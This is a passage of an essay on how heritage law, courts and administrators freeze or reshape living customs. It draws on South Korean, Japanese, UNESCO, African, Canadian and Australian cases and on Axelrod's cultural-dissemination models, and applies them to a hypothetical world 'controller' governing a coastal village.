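South Korea joined UNESCO's Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage in 2005. The convention treats heritage as something that communities keep remaking, which did not fit the country's existing law, which aimed to preserve original forms. Parliament passed a separate act for intangible heritage in 2015, effective March 2016. The act replaced the principle of preserving a practice's original form (*wonhyeong*) with maintaining its "typical form" (*jeonhyeong*), the essential characteristics that give the practice its value.

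The new principle is an improvement because it allows details to change as long as the essence survives, but somebody still has to say what the essence is. Oh cites a Korean critic, Kwon Hyukhee, who argues that a tradition's practitioners should define it before any government or expert panel does. The elders and the reformers on the coast disagree about what is essential to the initiation, so a controller that defined its essence would settle their dispute for them, even if it allowed any amount of variation afterward.

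The government also began to designate practices without certifying anyone. By Oh's count, it designated 26 items between 2016 and August 2024, and 19 of them, including kimchi making, wrestling, underfloor heating and salt making, had no holder or holding organization. Certifying one person as the holder of kimchi making would make little sense, and the state can't pay a monthly allowance to millions of people. Instead, local organizations apply for money for festivals, classes or research, and an agency picks the projects it will fund.

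In December 2020 the heritage agency introduced separate criteria for judging traditional knowledge and everyday customs.

| Criterion | General items | Knowledge and customs |
|---|---|---|
| Historical value | 20 | 20 |
| Scholarly value | 15 | 15 |
| Technical and artistic quality | 15 | none |
| Representativeness | 20 | 30 |
| Continuity of form | 5 | none |
| Contribution to the community's identity | 10 | 15 |
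| Contribution to diversity and creativity | 5 | 5 |
| Frequency and scope of performance | 5 | none |
| Active transmission | 5 | 15 |

The agency dropped artistic quality, the criterion that had encouraged villagers to exaggerate. It also stopped scoring continuity of form, because people practice these customs differently in different places. It then designated harvesting shellfish on tidal flats in 2021, wearing hanbok (traditional dress) and playing the board game yut in 2022, and five traditional holidays in 2023. None of these designations requires anyone to celebrate the new year in a particular way. But the 30 points for representativeness reward customs that stand for Korea as a whole, so a peculiar custom from one village would score badly. Diversity and creativity earn only 5 points out of 100 in either column.

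A 2022 amendment recognized the "heritage community", a group with a shared bond and identity that voluntarily practices and passes on a tradition. (Hahm and Kim trace the idea to the 2015 act.) The legal definition is close to UNESCO's idea of a community, but the state has mostly used the category where it could not identify a holder, and for many items the official community is the entire country. The National Heritage Act, which took effect in May 2024, replaced the term "cultural property" with "heritage", separated intangible heritage from cultural and natural heritage, and defined intangible heritage as something that communities constantly recreate.

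The older approach survives under the new definition. The rules for intangible heritage still refer to typical forms and list cultivating national identity as a basic principle, and the state still decides what has value. In a separate account of tea making, an early example of a designation without a holder, Hahm reports that officials kept testing for authenticity and originality, and that local tea makers accepted the new system only reluctantly. Korea needed more than fifty years and pressure from abroad to get this far. A world controller would have no foreign convention to prompt it to rethink its definitions.

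### Japan's decision to keep records

Korea had copied much of its 1962 act from Japan, but Japan treated folk customs differently. Its 1950 Law for the Protection of Cultural Properties was the first in the world to protect intangible heritage. After a revision in 1954, the state designated refined arts such as Noh and Kabuki theater and certified their best performers, whom the public calls Living National Treasures. Officials collected and documented folk customs but did not designate them, reasoning that customs naturally arise and disappear, so nobody could keep them in an original form.

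Part of the reason was snobbery, since officials regarded folk customs as the everyday habits of ordinary people, without artistic value. But some folklorists had a better reason to favor recording. They warned that designation would standardize or fossilize the chosen customs, and that customs the state had passed over would suffer from the comparison.

By the 1970s, rapid economic growth was drawing people out of the countryside, and recording a dance seemed a poor substitute for keeping it alive. In 1975 the state began to designate important folk customs, though it still certified no individual holders. Aikawa-Faure reports that the problems the folklorists had predicted then appeared. People concentrated on preserving the outward form of a custom, sometimes for tourists, and lost its spirit. Her examples are a rice-planting dance and a sword dance from Iwate in northern Japan. Meanwhile,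 unlisted customs attracted less and less attention.

Japanese officials documented folk customs to understand how daily life had evolved. To measure change they needed a starting point, so they used each custom's original form as their reference. That form could then serve as a standard of authenticity, which discouraged the evolution the officials wanted to study. A controller that monitored the coast for signs of cultural loss would also need a starting point. It could avoid the same mistake only if nobody's funding, land or reputation depended on how far the villagers had moved from that starting point.

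Recording the initiation does nothing to keep land or children in the village. But it leaves the villagers free to do what they like, and it gives later generations something to revive or argue with. If the controller protects the conditions of village life by other means, such as the ban on outsiders buying land, recording may be all it should do for the initiation itself.

### UNESCO's definition and its lists

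UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its convention on intangible heritage in 2003. A practice qualifies if the people concerned recognize it as part of their heritage, which the convention describes as "constantly recreated by communities and groups" in response to their surroundings and history. A state that followed this definition would treat the practice as a living tradition, with no original form to enforce.

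The convention also set up two international lists, a Representative List and a List of Intangible Cultural Heritage in Need of Urgent Safeguarding. The anthropologist Bortolotto (2025) writes in *Will Heritage Save Us?* that they have more than 700 entries. She argues that in practice the lists help decide what counts as heritage. New entries increasingly involve water management, health care or social inclusion, which match United Nations goals. Korean villages had similarly learned to emphasize artistry for their judges.

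An earlier UNESCO program had selected 90 "masterpieces" by 2005, which moved to the Representative List in 2008. Candidates had to be both outstanding and at risk of disappearing. The anthropologist Peter Nas, quoted in the Library of Congress' *Folklife at the International Level*, pointed out that these requirements conflict, because excellent traditions are often in no danger and endangered ones have often lost some of their quality. He also saw a paradox in using a global organization to defend local cultures against globalization. The paradox would be much sharper for a controller, which would be more global than any institution before it.

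The scholar Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett made a deeper criticism of the list of masterpieces in 2004, arguing that valuing and regulating a practice changes how the people who do it relate to it. A villager who leads the initiation because it is item 412 on a world list is doing something different from one who leads it because his uncle did, even if he performs every step correctly. A flexible definition of the practice can't prevent this change, because the change doesn't depend on a strict original form.

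UNESCO named the Jemaa el-Fna, a market square in Marrakesh famous for its storytellers, a masterpiece of oral and intangible heritage in 2001, and the Library of Congress credits the international attention with helping to save it from developers. The folklorist Valdimar Hafstein writes that the honor also brought a ten-year plan, a local commission, weekly storytelling sessions and inventories of performers. He calls safeguarding "dispossession by another name", because local people have to give experts and administrators control over what they do. Korea's women divers, who harvest seafood off Jeju Island without special diving equipment, face a similar but less obvious problem. They had organized themselves by village, but have formed regional bodies since UNESCO listed their culture in 2016. Hahm and Kim report a concern that government policy could displace the older divers who lead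 the villages.

UNESCO has responded to such criticism. In 2015 it published ethical principles under which governments should respect communities and include them in decisions about their heritage. One principle is that authenticity and exclusivity should not be obstacles to safeguarding, which is almost a direct rejection of the Korean law of 1962. The convention's operational directives, revised in 2016, present heritage as a resource for sustainable development, including peace and security, and put less weight on rescuing dying traditions. UNESCO also began to use the term "living heritage".

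These replies answer the objection about frozen forms rather well, but they do less to address control. In the ICH NGO Forum's *Intangible heritage, from safeguarding anxiety to sustainable futures* (2023), the heritage researcher Marilena Alivizatou notes that participation is still hard to achieve and can become an empty word where one side has most of the power. The directives may also add a new pressure, because a body that values traditions as a resource for peace has a reason to prefer the peaceful ones.

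### Aalst and Ath

The convention covers only heritage that is compatible with human rights, sustainable development, and "mutual respect among communities, groups, and individuals". The anthropologist Richard Kurin of the Smithsonian Institution objected in 2004 that a great deal of traditional culture would fail this test. Peoples sing about victorious kings, conversions and martyrs, and many of their stories are about wrongs their neighbors did. He also disliked how a list breaks a culture into separate items.

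In Aalst, a Belgian town, people spend the carnival before Lent mocking politicians, the royal family, the Church and one another. UNESCO added the carnival to its Representative List of intangible heritage in 2010. In the 2019 parade, one float carried giant figures of Orthodox Jews with hooked noses and bags of money. Jewish organizations protested, and many townspeople answered that carnival makes fun of everyone. That December UNESCO's committee took Aalst off the list, the first time it had removed an entry. The town had already said it would give up the listing, and the next carnival included more caricatures of Jews.

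Aalst's carnival centers on new floats every year, so the townspeople were constantly recreating the tradition, as the convention requires, but what they created was antisemitic. The committee had to choose between its commitments to constant recreation and mutual respect, and it chose mutual respect.

Ath, another Belgian town, lost its heritage listing over a part of its procession that had not changed. Giants parade through the town every August, and the procession belonged to a joint listing of giants and dragons in Belgium and France. Since the nineteenth century it had also included the "Savage", a white man in black face paint, with chains and a ring through his nose. Anti-racist groups objected to him, defenders said he was a beloved local figure, and in 2022 the committee removed Ath from the listing. Keeping him would have fully satisfied Korea's old principle of original form.

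Together, the decisions let a community change its tradition or leave it alone, as long as the result is respectful. There is a good argument for this limit. A protector that kept honoring the Aalst floats would have sided against Belgian Jews, and no town has a right to the honor of a listing. The committee did not ban anything, and Aalst held its carnival without UNESCO's approval. By the definition of a living tradition, the carnival may have been freer than before.

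A controller could not withdraw its recognition as harmlessly as UNESCO can. If that recognition brought land, schools and a salary for the elders, losing it might mean losing the tradition. The coast's old songs almost certainly insult the people inland. A limited controller could ignore the songs, since no one has turned to violence, and keep protecting the land whatever the villagers sang. An extensive controller would have the same reason as UNESCO to object, and much more power to insist. The villagers would soon learn which verses to leave out, so the listed traditions would become more peaceful even if the controller never banned a song.

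### The fight over the Dano festival

The people of Gangneung, on South Korea's east coast, celebrate Dano around the fifth day of the fifth lunar month with shamanic rites and a masked play. China's Dragon Boat Festival falls on the same day, and its Chinese name, Duanwu, uses the same characters as Dano. When UNESCO honored the Gangneung festival in 2005, many Chinese people were furious because they thought Korea had claimed a Chinese holiday. The honor gave Korea no such claim, and UNESCO listed the Dragon Boat Festival in 2009. That year it also listed a farmers' dance of China's Korean minority as a Chinese entry, and Oh reports that this caused a backlash in Korea.

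The quarrel then led South Korea to change its law. In 2011 China put the Korean folk song "Arirang", which its Korean minority also sings, on its own heritage list. South Korea couldn't protect the song in the same way, because its law required a certified holder and "Arirang" belongs to everyone. The government got the song onto UNESCO's list in 2012, changed the rules, and designated it at home in 2015. Officials cited the Chinese listing and the growing international competition over heritage as reasons for a new heritage act. Competition with China was therefore part of why South Korea dropped the holder requirement, which had done much to fix its traditions in one form.

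People on both sides had celebrated the festival and sung the songs for generations without much friction. The listings gave the existing rivalry between the two countries a new object, because each entry names a country and readers take that to mean the country owns the tradition. A controller that registered each tradition under one people would create millions of entries like these. By Patten's reasoning, two festivals can both genuinely descend from the same older one, and a register can record that. UNESCO did this in 2018, when it listed traditional Korean wrestling as a joint entry for North and South Korea, which had never signed a peace treaty.

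## How courts and administrators freeze the customs they recognise

A heritage listing mostly affects a community's reputation and income, but a court that enforces a custom can decide who keeps a house or who leads a village. Many states let communities settle marriage, inheritance, land and leadership by their own rules. A stabilizing controller would have good reason to do the same, since a single world code would offend almost everyone, but it would first have to find out what each community's rules were.

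Suppose a fisherman dies, leaving a boat, a widow and two daughters, and his brother claims the boat. The controller asks the elders, who say that a boat goes to the nearest male relative. That is roughly true, but families had always met to discuss such claims, and a widow with small children often kept the boat if she could find someone to sail it. If the controller records the elders' answer and gives the brother the boat, the next brother who claims one has no reason to attend a family meeting, because he knows he will win.

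### The elders whom colonial officials consulted

Britain governed much of colonial Africa through chiefs and local courts, a policy known as indirect rule. It was cheap because it needed few British officials. Those officials supervised courts that applied unwritten customs, often in languages the officials didn't speak. They wanted definite rules, so they asked chiefs and older men what the customs were and put the answers into court records, handbooks and sometimes legal codes.

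Before magistrates had handbooks of custom, people in a dispute mostly used customs as arguments. Each side cited the principles that favored it, while relatives and neighbors pushed for an outcome both could accept. An elder who said that a wife must obey her husband's family might be stating an opening position, but a magistrate who read the same sentence in a handbook used it to decide the case.

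The historian Martin Chanock traced this process in what are now Malawi and Zambia in *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985). Young men were leaving to earn wages in mines and towns, and some women were leaving their marriages. Older men who feared losing control of both told officials that custom had always punished adultery severely and given husbands and fathers great authority. The officials, who were also worried about disorder, believed them. Chanock argued that much of the resulting customary law expressed these men's anxieties about the present, although everyone involved described it as ancient.

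In *The Invention of Tradition in Colonial Africa* (1983), the historian Terence Ranger described how elders used appeals to tradition against the young, men against women, paramount chiefs against their subjects, and long-settled people against immigrants. Colonial officials assumed that every African belonged to one tribe with one set of customs, although many Africans had previously moved among overlapping loyalties.

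The political theorist Mahmood Mamdani attributed the freezing of custom more to force than to writing. In *Citizen and Subject* (1996) he described a "decentralized despotism" in which a chief could make rules, judge people under them and punish those who disobeyed. Earlier chiefs had often needed the support of councils and kin, and unhappy followers could move away. The colonial state weakened these restraints by backing its chosen chief. On this account, even an unwritten custom can freeze once the person who declares it no longer has to persuade anyone.

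Later historians thought the word "invention" gave colonial officials too much credit. Ranger retreated from it in the 1990s because it made Africans look like passive recipients of other people's ideas. Thomas Spear argued in 2003 that officials could not make up whatever customs they liked, since a chief who enforced rules that nobody accepted lost his authority and became of little use to them. This limit would protect the coastal villagers much less. Colonial governments were thinly staffed and needed chiefs whom people would obey, whereas a controller with its own monitoring and police could enforce a mistaken version of a custom indefinitely.

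### An heir without an heir's duties

In *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004), the Constitutional Court of South Africa examined one frozen rule in detail. Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter, lived with Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker, in a temporary shelter outside Cape Town. He had used state housing subsidies to buy the property and materials for a house, but he died in 2002 before anyone could build it. He left two young daughters and no will.

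The Black Administration Act of 1927 required officials to distribute the property of most Africans who died without a will by "Black law and custom". The magistrate took this to mean that only a male relative could inherit, so he appointed as heir the dead man's father, who lived far away in the Eastern Cape and intended to sell the property to pay for the funeral.

The rule came from an earlier arrangement in which a family's land and cattle supported all its members and the senior male managed them. When he died, his eldest son took over as *indlalifa*, or successor, and had to support the widow and the children, from his own pocket if necessary. The widow could stop him from wasting the family's property, and the family could remove him if he failed in his duties. Justice Sandile Ngcobo wrote that calling such a man an heir had led people to mistake him for the owner.

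Statutes, textbooks, expert writings and earlier judgments recorded the part of the custom that made the eldest male the heir. Families then moved to cities and split into smaller households, and an heir could take the property without taking on the duties. The legal scholar Thandabantu Nhlapo, whom the court quoted, described how colonial law further distorted custom by making women permanent legal minors, although in earlier times everyone under the household head had been a minor, including his unmarried sons. Women also lost the chance to use informal pressure to turn the rules to their advantage.

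Meanwhile, ordinary practice had kept changing. South Africa's Law Reform Commission reported that widows often took over their husbands' land, especially if they had young children, and that some families let the youngest son inherit instead of the eldest. Magistrates still applied the rules in the textbook. The judges therefore distinguished official customary law, the version in statutes and books, from living customary law, the rules people follow and adapt. Ngcobo added a third version, the one universities teach, and said that all three differ.

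The court found that the 1927 act had "ossified" African custom while lawmakers were steadily removing patriarchal rules from the law that applied to whites. The law's defenders could no longer argue that the textbook version had kept custom alive under a hostile government. A similar gap could open on the coast if inland law kept changing while the controller enforced the elders' answer about boats.

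### Rights that depend on a date

Canada's courts have tried to avoid freezing custom but have partly done so anyway. Since 1982 the constitution has recognized the "existing aboriginal and treaty rights" of indigenous peoples. In *R. v. Sparrow* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide what "existing" meant. Ronald Sparrow, a member of the Musqueam people in Vancouver, had fished in 1984 with a 45-fathom net when his band's license allowed only 25 fathoms. He argued that the limit violated an aboriginal right.

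The government claimed that a century of fishing regulations had extinguished the Musqueam right to fish. The court replied that controlling a right in great detail doesn't end it. It also rejected "frozen rights" and held that existing rights must be free to evolve. The Musqueam right was therefore not defined by the regulations in force when the constitution was adopted in 1982. From 1917 the government had issued fishing permits to individuals, and by 1969 the Musqueam catch had become minor or nonexistent. In 1978 it began licensing the band as a whole, at first with nets of up to 75 fathoms, and the number of members fishing for food rose from 19 to 64. If the constitution had been adopted a few years earlier, defining the right by the regulations of the time would have locked in a nearly worthless right.

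The Supreme Court of Canada sent Sparrow's case back for trial instead of acquitting him. Under the test it set, Sparrow had to show that the net limit interfered with his right to fish, and the government then had to justify the limit. Conservation could be a sufficient reason, but a vague appeal to the public interest could not. After conservation, Indigenous food fishing took priority over all other fishing.

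*Sparrow* settled that old rights could take new forms. The judges said less about how to recognise a right, because nobody seriously doubted that the Musqueam had always fished for salmon. They remarked in passing that salmon was an integral part of Musqueam life. Six years later, the court required a practice to be integral to a people's culture before it could be recognised as a right.

Dorothy Van der Peet, a member of the Stó:lō people of the Fraser River, sold ten salmon for fifty dollars. Her relatives had caught them under a license that allowed fishing for food but not for sale. She lost her case in the Supreme Court of Canada, *R. v. Van der Peet* (1996), where the majority held that an activity counts as an aboriginal right only if it is part of a practice, custom or tradition integral to the group's distinctive culture before contact with Europeans. The Stó:lō had traded fish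 before contact, but, as the Centre for First Nations Governance's *R. v. Van der Peet* explains, the court did not think this trade was important enough to be integral to their culture.

The majority denied that it had frozen anything, since a group may carry on an old practice by modern means. A people whose ancestors fished for food with spears can now use motorboats. But if their ancestors fished mainly to eat, starting to sell the catch counts as a new activity, which the constitution doesn't protect. On the same day the court found that the Heiltsuk, farther up the Pacific coast, did have a commercial right, because they had traded large amounts of herring eggs before Europeans arrived.

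Two judges dissented. Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé thought the moment of contact was an arbitrary cutoff and nearly impossible for claimants to investigate. She would have protected practices that had been integral to a community for a substantial continuous period, and suggested 20 to 50 years. Justice Beverley McLachlin objected that judges would differ over what was integral. She would have asked what the people's own laws and customs had entitled them to. For the Stó:lō this was a living from the river, and she would have let them obtain the same living by selling fish.

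In *The Supreme Court's Van der Peet Trilogy*, Russel Barsh and James Youngblood Henderson objected to another part of the ruling. As they read *Sparrow*, a group had to show that its ancestors practiced the activity and that no government had properly extinguished the right. Under the new test it also had to prove that the activity was central to its culture, and even then the right existed only as far as judges found it compatible with Canadian law as a whole.

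John Borrows, an Anishinaabe legal scholar, made the best-known criticism in *Frozen Rights in Canada*, an essay from the late 1990s. He argued that the test protects what was once central to a community's survival rather than what is central now. He added that other Canadians would hardly accept a constitution that limited their rights to what was integral to European culture before their ancestors crossed the Atlantic. I think this comparison is a decisive argument against the cutoff date, but it doesn't show how else a court should distinguish a community's special rights from those of any other group that wants to sell fish.

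The Canadian court has since loosened the test but still uses a cut-off date. Because the Métis, a people of mixed indigenous and European descent, did not exist before contact, the court asked in 2003 about their practices before Europeans gained effective control of their area. In 2006 it upheld a right to cut wood for houses and furniture. The Centre for First Nations Governance's *R. v. Sappier* notes that the judges no longer required a practice to be a defining feature of the culture, and accepted that people had used wood to survive. In *R. v. Desautel* (2021), the court let a member of a tribe based in Washington State claim a right to hunt in British Columbia, because his people were the modern successors of a group that had lived there at contact.

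For a stabilizing controller, the obvious equivalent of contact is the day it takes power. It would have excellent records of every custom on that day and could promise to protect them all. The promise would cover the year-long initiation on the coast, but not the three-week version or any custom invented later. The controller could keep this promise perfectly, let people use any technology they liked, and still tie every community's legal rights to how it lived in a single year.

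### Traditions that someone interrupted

Australian law also requires continuity of custom. The Native Title Act of 1993 lets Indigenous Australians hold rights to land under their traditional laws and customs. The Yorta Yorta people claimed land and waters around the Murray and Goulburn rivers in southeastern Australia. In 1998 the trial judge, Howard Olney, rejected the claim, finding that the "tide of history" had washed away their observance of traditional law.

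Olney relied heavily on the memoirs of Edward Curr, a white settler who had grazed sheep in the area in the 1840s. The claimants said their tradition was to take only as much food from the land as they needed. Olney gave this little weight, partly because Curr had described their ancestors as wasteful. In an 1881 petition, Aboriginal residents had asked the government for land because settlers had taken theirs. Olney used the petition as evidence that they had already lost their traditional connection to the land.

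The High Court of Australia upheld the result by five votes to two in *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v Victoria* (2002). In the leading judgment, the judges accepted that traditional laws may change to some degree, but held that the society must have observed them substantially without interruption since Britain claimed sovereignty. If a people stops observing its customs and its descendants later revive them, the revived customs count as new. The judges reasoned that after British sovereignty no other legal system could create new rights in land.

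Justices Mary Gaudron and Michael Kirby dissented. They thought a community could remain the same community, with adapted traditions, even after its people had scattered or lost the use of their land. The majority's view is harsh toward peoples whose governments drove them off their land or banned their languages, because it treats the reason for an interruption as largely irrelevant. It is also harsher than Patten's account, which allows a culture to come back after seeming to die out.

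A controller that followed the Australian rule would give the strongest rights to communities that had changed least, often because outsiders had left them alone. Young people on the coast might then have to choose between reforming the initiation and keeping the village's claim to its land. Elders could truthfully tell them that any gap in the practice might lead to everyone losing their homes, and this could stop the reform without any official forbidding it.

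### Letting the community change its own rule

Hosi (Chief) Fofoza Nwamitwa of the Valoyi community, in northern South Africa, died in 1968 without a son. Custom did not then allow a woman to lead, so his brother Richard succeeded him instead of his eldest daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana, according to Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022). The Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality* (2008) reports that in December 1996 the royal family resolved to end the male-only rule and make Shilubana the next chief. Richard died in 2001, and his son Sidwell claimed the position under the old custom.

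Two lower courts ruled for Sidwell after finding no woman chief in the Valoyi's past. In June 2008 the Constitutional Court unanimously reversed them. It agreed that past practice did not allow Shilubana to lead, but held that the traditional authorities had the power to change the custom and had used that power. Courts must still consider past practice, along with the need for legal certainty, the rights of people who relied on the old rule, and the constitution's guarantees. The legal scholar Pierre de Vos welcomed the decision in *Victory for woman in developing customary law* (2008), on his blog Constitutionally Speaking, because he thought it better for a community to develop its own custom than for a court to do so. He had suggested the winning approach to lawyers on Shilubana's side.

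In *Bhe*, the court had instead found the male-only inheritance rule unconstitutional and replaced it with an amended version of the general inheritance statute, so the two girls inherited their father's property. The judges considered adapting the custom but didn't have enough evidence of what the living rule was. They also feared that case-by-case reform would be slow and uneven, with magistrates falling back on the textbooks while more widows and daughters lost their homes.

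Ngcobo dissented on the remedy. He agreed that excluding women was unconstitutional, but wanted to let women be successors and keep the rest of the institution, including its duties. G. J. van Niekerk later argued along similar lines in *Succession, Living Indigenous Law and Ubuntu in the Constitutional Court* that abolishing the rule would widen the gap between official law and the law people live by. The majority had tried to reduce this danger by letting families agree on a different division, as long as officials checked that stronger relatives were not exploiting weaker ones. It also called its order temporary, but in 2009 Parliament passed a statute that largely made the arrangement permanent.

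The facts explain much of the difference between the cases. The Valoyi authorities had already changed their rule, so the judges only had to decide whether they were entitled to. In *Bhe*, no identifiable body had made a decision that the court could uphold, the rule affected people in many communities, and two children were about to lose their home. Replacing a custom makes most sense when the people it harms have no say in changing it and urgently need relief.

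*Shilubana* is also an easy case in one respect, because the community moved toward the equality that the constitution already required. If the Valoyi had admitted women in 1996 and excluded them again in 2006, the court would very probably have rejected the second change. The Supreme Court of Canada went further in a community's favor in *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024). The First Nation, a self-governing people in the Yukon, required its leaders to live on its own land. Cindy Dickson, who lived in Whitehorse because her son needed medical care there, challenged the rule as discriminatory. The court accepted that the rule infringed her right to equality, but a majority upheld it to protect the community's distinct way of governing itself.

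### Who speaks for the community

Courts applying the Canadian and Australian tests look mainly at what a custom was, while the court in *Shilubana* asked who could change it now. A controller that wanted traditions to stay alive would do better to start with the question in *Shilubana*, because an authority that consults only the past will reject anything new, even a reform that every member wants. But the controller would then have to decide who holds the power to change custom.

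The newspaper Sowetan's *Score one for women* (2008) called the Valoyi reformers a "faction" of the tribe. A royal family passed the resolution and traditional authorities then took it up, but Sidwell had supporters too. Officials who accept the word of a recognized council run the same risk as colonial officials who accepted the word of chiefs, even when the council's decision is progressive. The change also upset settled expectations, since Sidwell could reasonably have expected to become chief under the old rule, and two courts had agreed with him.

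Some anthropologists and lawyers doubt that communities have rules of succession that need amending. *Succession of women to traditional leadership* (Bekker and Boonzaaier, 2008) criticized the court for insisting that the Valoyi had a "law" of succession rather than a looser rule. In a later dispute over the kingship of the amaMpondo, researchers at the University of Cape Town told the Constitutional Court that communities had often chosen the leader with the most support and cited genealogical rules afterward to justify the choice. The Mail & Guardian reported that the court decided the 2013 case on a narrower ground and left that argument aside. If the researchers are right, a controller that asked the coastal villagers for their rule of succession could get a sincere answer describing a rule that had never determined who became leader.

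Judges can reduce the uncertainty by hearing more people. In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), the Constitutional Court had to decide whether a Tsonga man needed his first wife's consent to marry a second. It asked for more evidence and heard from chiefs, ordinary members of the community and scholars, whose accounts did not entirely agree. The majority treated these differences as normal for a living system. It then required the first wife's consent for further marriages in future, to the extent that the custom did not already require it.

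A controller could interview all four thousand villagers every year, far more people than any court could consult, which would largely solve the problem of evidence that the judges faced in *Bhe*. But even a perfect survey would show only what people do now. If the controller made the most common practice a binding rule, families who did things differently would be breaking the law, and the next year's survey would show more agreement as a result. The controller would do less harm if it helped each family reach its own settlement, ruled only when that failed, and did not treat its ruling as binding on the next family.

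Recognized leaders may also try to stop others from speaking. In South Africa's North West province, the established leaders of a community obtained three court orders to stop some members from holding a traditional gathering to discuss breaking away from them. Eight members of the Constitutional Court set those orders aside in *Pilane v Pilane* (2013), the Mail & Guardian reported. The same problem arises over land when a mining company deals with a chief instead of with the families who live there. In 2018 the court protected a group of such families from eviction. Luthango, in *The End of Decentralized Despotism?*, expected the decision to shift power among communities, chiefs and mining companies.

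These rulings don't establish who truly speaks for a community, and a controller couldn't either. If it gave the power to change coastal custom to the elders, the reformers might never get their initiation. If it held a vote of all adults, it would be imposing its own idea of fair procedure on people who may have always decided by consensus. It could let the villagers change the procedure, but somebody would have to choose the procedure for the first such decision. Following *Pilane*, the controller could at least refuse to let its own police stop the reformers from meeting, even to plan a separate village.

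## How contact between cultures creates and erases differences

A controller could refuse to rule on the initiation and still change it greatly by building a road. If the trip inland took forty minutes instead of two days, young villagers would find jobs, spouses and songs there, and inland families would come to the coast for fish and perhaps houses. Such contact gives people new material for their own traditions, but it also makes neighbors more alike. Researchers have studied when each effect is stronger, mostly with simple computer models and small experiments. Their results suggest that a controller could damage a culture by isolating it as well as by opening it completely.

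### Why neighbors do not all become the same

In *The dissemination of culture* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod offered an explanation for why differences between people remain even if they grow more alike whenever they interact.

His model is a map of a hundred villages in ten rows of ten. Each village has a culture, which is a list of features such as language, religion and style of dress. Every feature can take one of several values, which Axelrod called traits. With five features and ten possible traits for each, a culture is a string of five digits, and the computer gives every village a random string at the start. It then repeats two steps many thousands of times:

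1. The computer picks a village at random, and one of that village's neighbors to the north, south, east or west.
2. The two villages interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already match. If they interact, the first village copies the neighbor's trait on one randomly chosen feature where they differ.

Suppose the first village has the culture 82330 and its neighbor has 67730. They match on the last two of their five digits, so the chance that they interact is 0.4. If they do, and the village copies the neighbor's first digit, its culture becomes 62330. They now match on three features, so the chance is 0.6 the next time the computer picks this pair. After another copy it is 0.8, and after one more the two cultures are identical, unless the village has copied different features from another neighbor in the meantime.

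Two neighbors with no traits in common never interact, so neither influences the other. Change therefore stops only when every pair of neighbors is either identical or completely different. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* explains that the model always reaches such a state eventually. In a hundred runs, the typical result was three surviving cultures, but fourteen runs ended with one and ten ended with more than six.

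Surprisingly, when Axelrod raised the number of features in each culture from five to ten, every run ended in one culture. With more features, two neighbors are more likely to have at least one in common, and one is enough for copying to begin. Raising the number of traits per feature from ten to fifteen had the opposite effect, leaving an average of twenty cultures. When he let villages deal with twelve neighbors instead of four, the average number of surviving cultures, across all the combinations of features and traits he tested, fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

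In Axelrod's model, the number of surviving cultures rose with the size of the map to about 23 at 12 by 12 villages, then fell to about two at 100 by 100. Axelrod at first took this pattern for a programming error. A large map takes much longer to settle, so stray traits have more time to travel and create a match between neighbors that had none. The effect could matter for a world controller, which would govern the largest possible map.

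In the final state, the map still has several cultures, but no village can change its own, because each neighbor either has nothing new or is too different to copy. On the coast, this would mean that the old language survived only because the villagers no longer dealt with anyone who spoke another, and nobody there would be writing songs in two languages.

Axelrod's model also gives a reason to expect small cultures to disappear even if nobody pressures them. He imagined six villages in a line, four with one culture and two with a version that differs in a single trait. Each exchange across the border moves it one village in either direction with equal probability, until one version is gone. The border starts closer to the small group's end, so the larger group takes over two times out of three. By the same arithmetic, a people of four thousand living beside four million very similar people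 would have about a one in a thousand chance of outlasting them. Axelrod concluded that the disappearance of a minority practice doesn't prove that it was worse or that people gained anything by conforming. A controller that saw the coastal dialect fade would need other evidence to conclude that its speakers were oppressed.

A reviewer for a political science journal recommended publishing the model but complained that nobody in it makes choices or tries to influence anyone and that "politics are absent". Axelrod deliberately left out central authority, although he acknowledged that church fathers and Napoleon had standardized parts of culture. He found only one real case to check the effect of territory size, a 1977 study of languages in the Solomon Islands, and it contradicted the model. Larger islands had more languages, probably because languages drift apart within a large island and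 because its environments vary more.

### Small random changes

Axelrod's villages only copy each other, but real people also misremember things, get bored and invent. He considered adding such random changes, which he called cultural drift, but found the results too complicated to describe. *Global culture* (Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2003) adds them by occasionally picking a random village and giving one of its features a random value.

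Very rare random changes destroyed the variety. The physicists let the model settle, altered a single trait, let it settle again, and repeated this many times. The map always ended up with one culture. This happened because two neighbors with nothing in common do not interact until one happens to pick up a trait that the other has. They can then interact, and the copying usually goes on until they match completely.

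Frequent random changes had the opposite effect, because new differences appeared faster than copying could remove them. Klemm and colleagues calculated that the turning point comes when the chance of a random change at each step is about 1 divided by N ln N, where N is the number of villages. For a hundred villages that is one change in about 460 steps, and for ten thousand it is one in about 92,000. Each of the ten thousand villages gets a turn about once every ten thousand steps, so one random change anywhere on the map every nine rounds or so is enough to keep it varied. In a very large world, almost any rate of random change would be enough.

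On the varied map they found, no culture keeps its form or borders for long. Even the uniform map changes, as one culture replaces another over long periods. *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* (2025) reports that when traits vary by degree, large societies under constant drift also stay fragmented, and their cultures never fully settle.

Whether cultural variety is good for living traditions depends on what kind of variety survives. The sociologists Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, repeated the experiment with up to 84 neighbors for each person and occasional mistakes about who was similar to whom. In a population of ten thousand, a random-change rate of one in a million produced a single culture. At a rate of one in ten thousand, groups averaged barely more than one member. Almost everyone differed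 from everyone else and no distinct peoples remained, a state the sociologists called anomie.

Flache and Macy traced both failures to Axelrod's assumption that each person copies one neighbor at a time. In their version, each person looks at all similar neighbors together and adopts the most common trait, so a lone deviant rarely converts anyone. Variety lasted far longer. With ten thousand people, the largest culture never held more than about 6 percent of them at any rate of random change they tried. They could not rule out that variety would eventually collapse, because the largest culture was still growing very slowly when they ran the model ten times longer. In earlier work they had also found that if even one feature, such as the usual age of marriage, can blend by degrees, everyone ends up the same.

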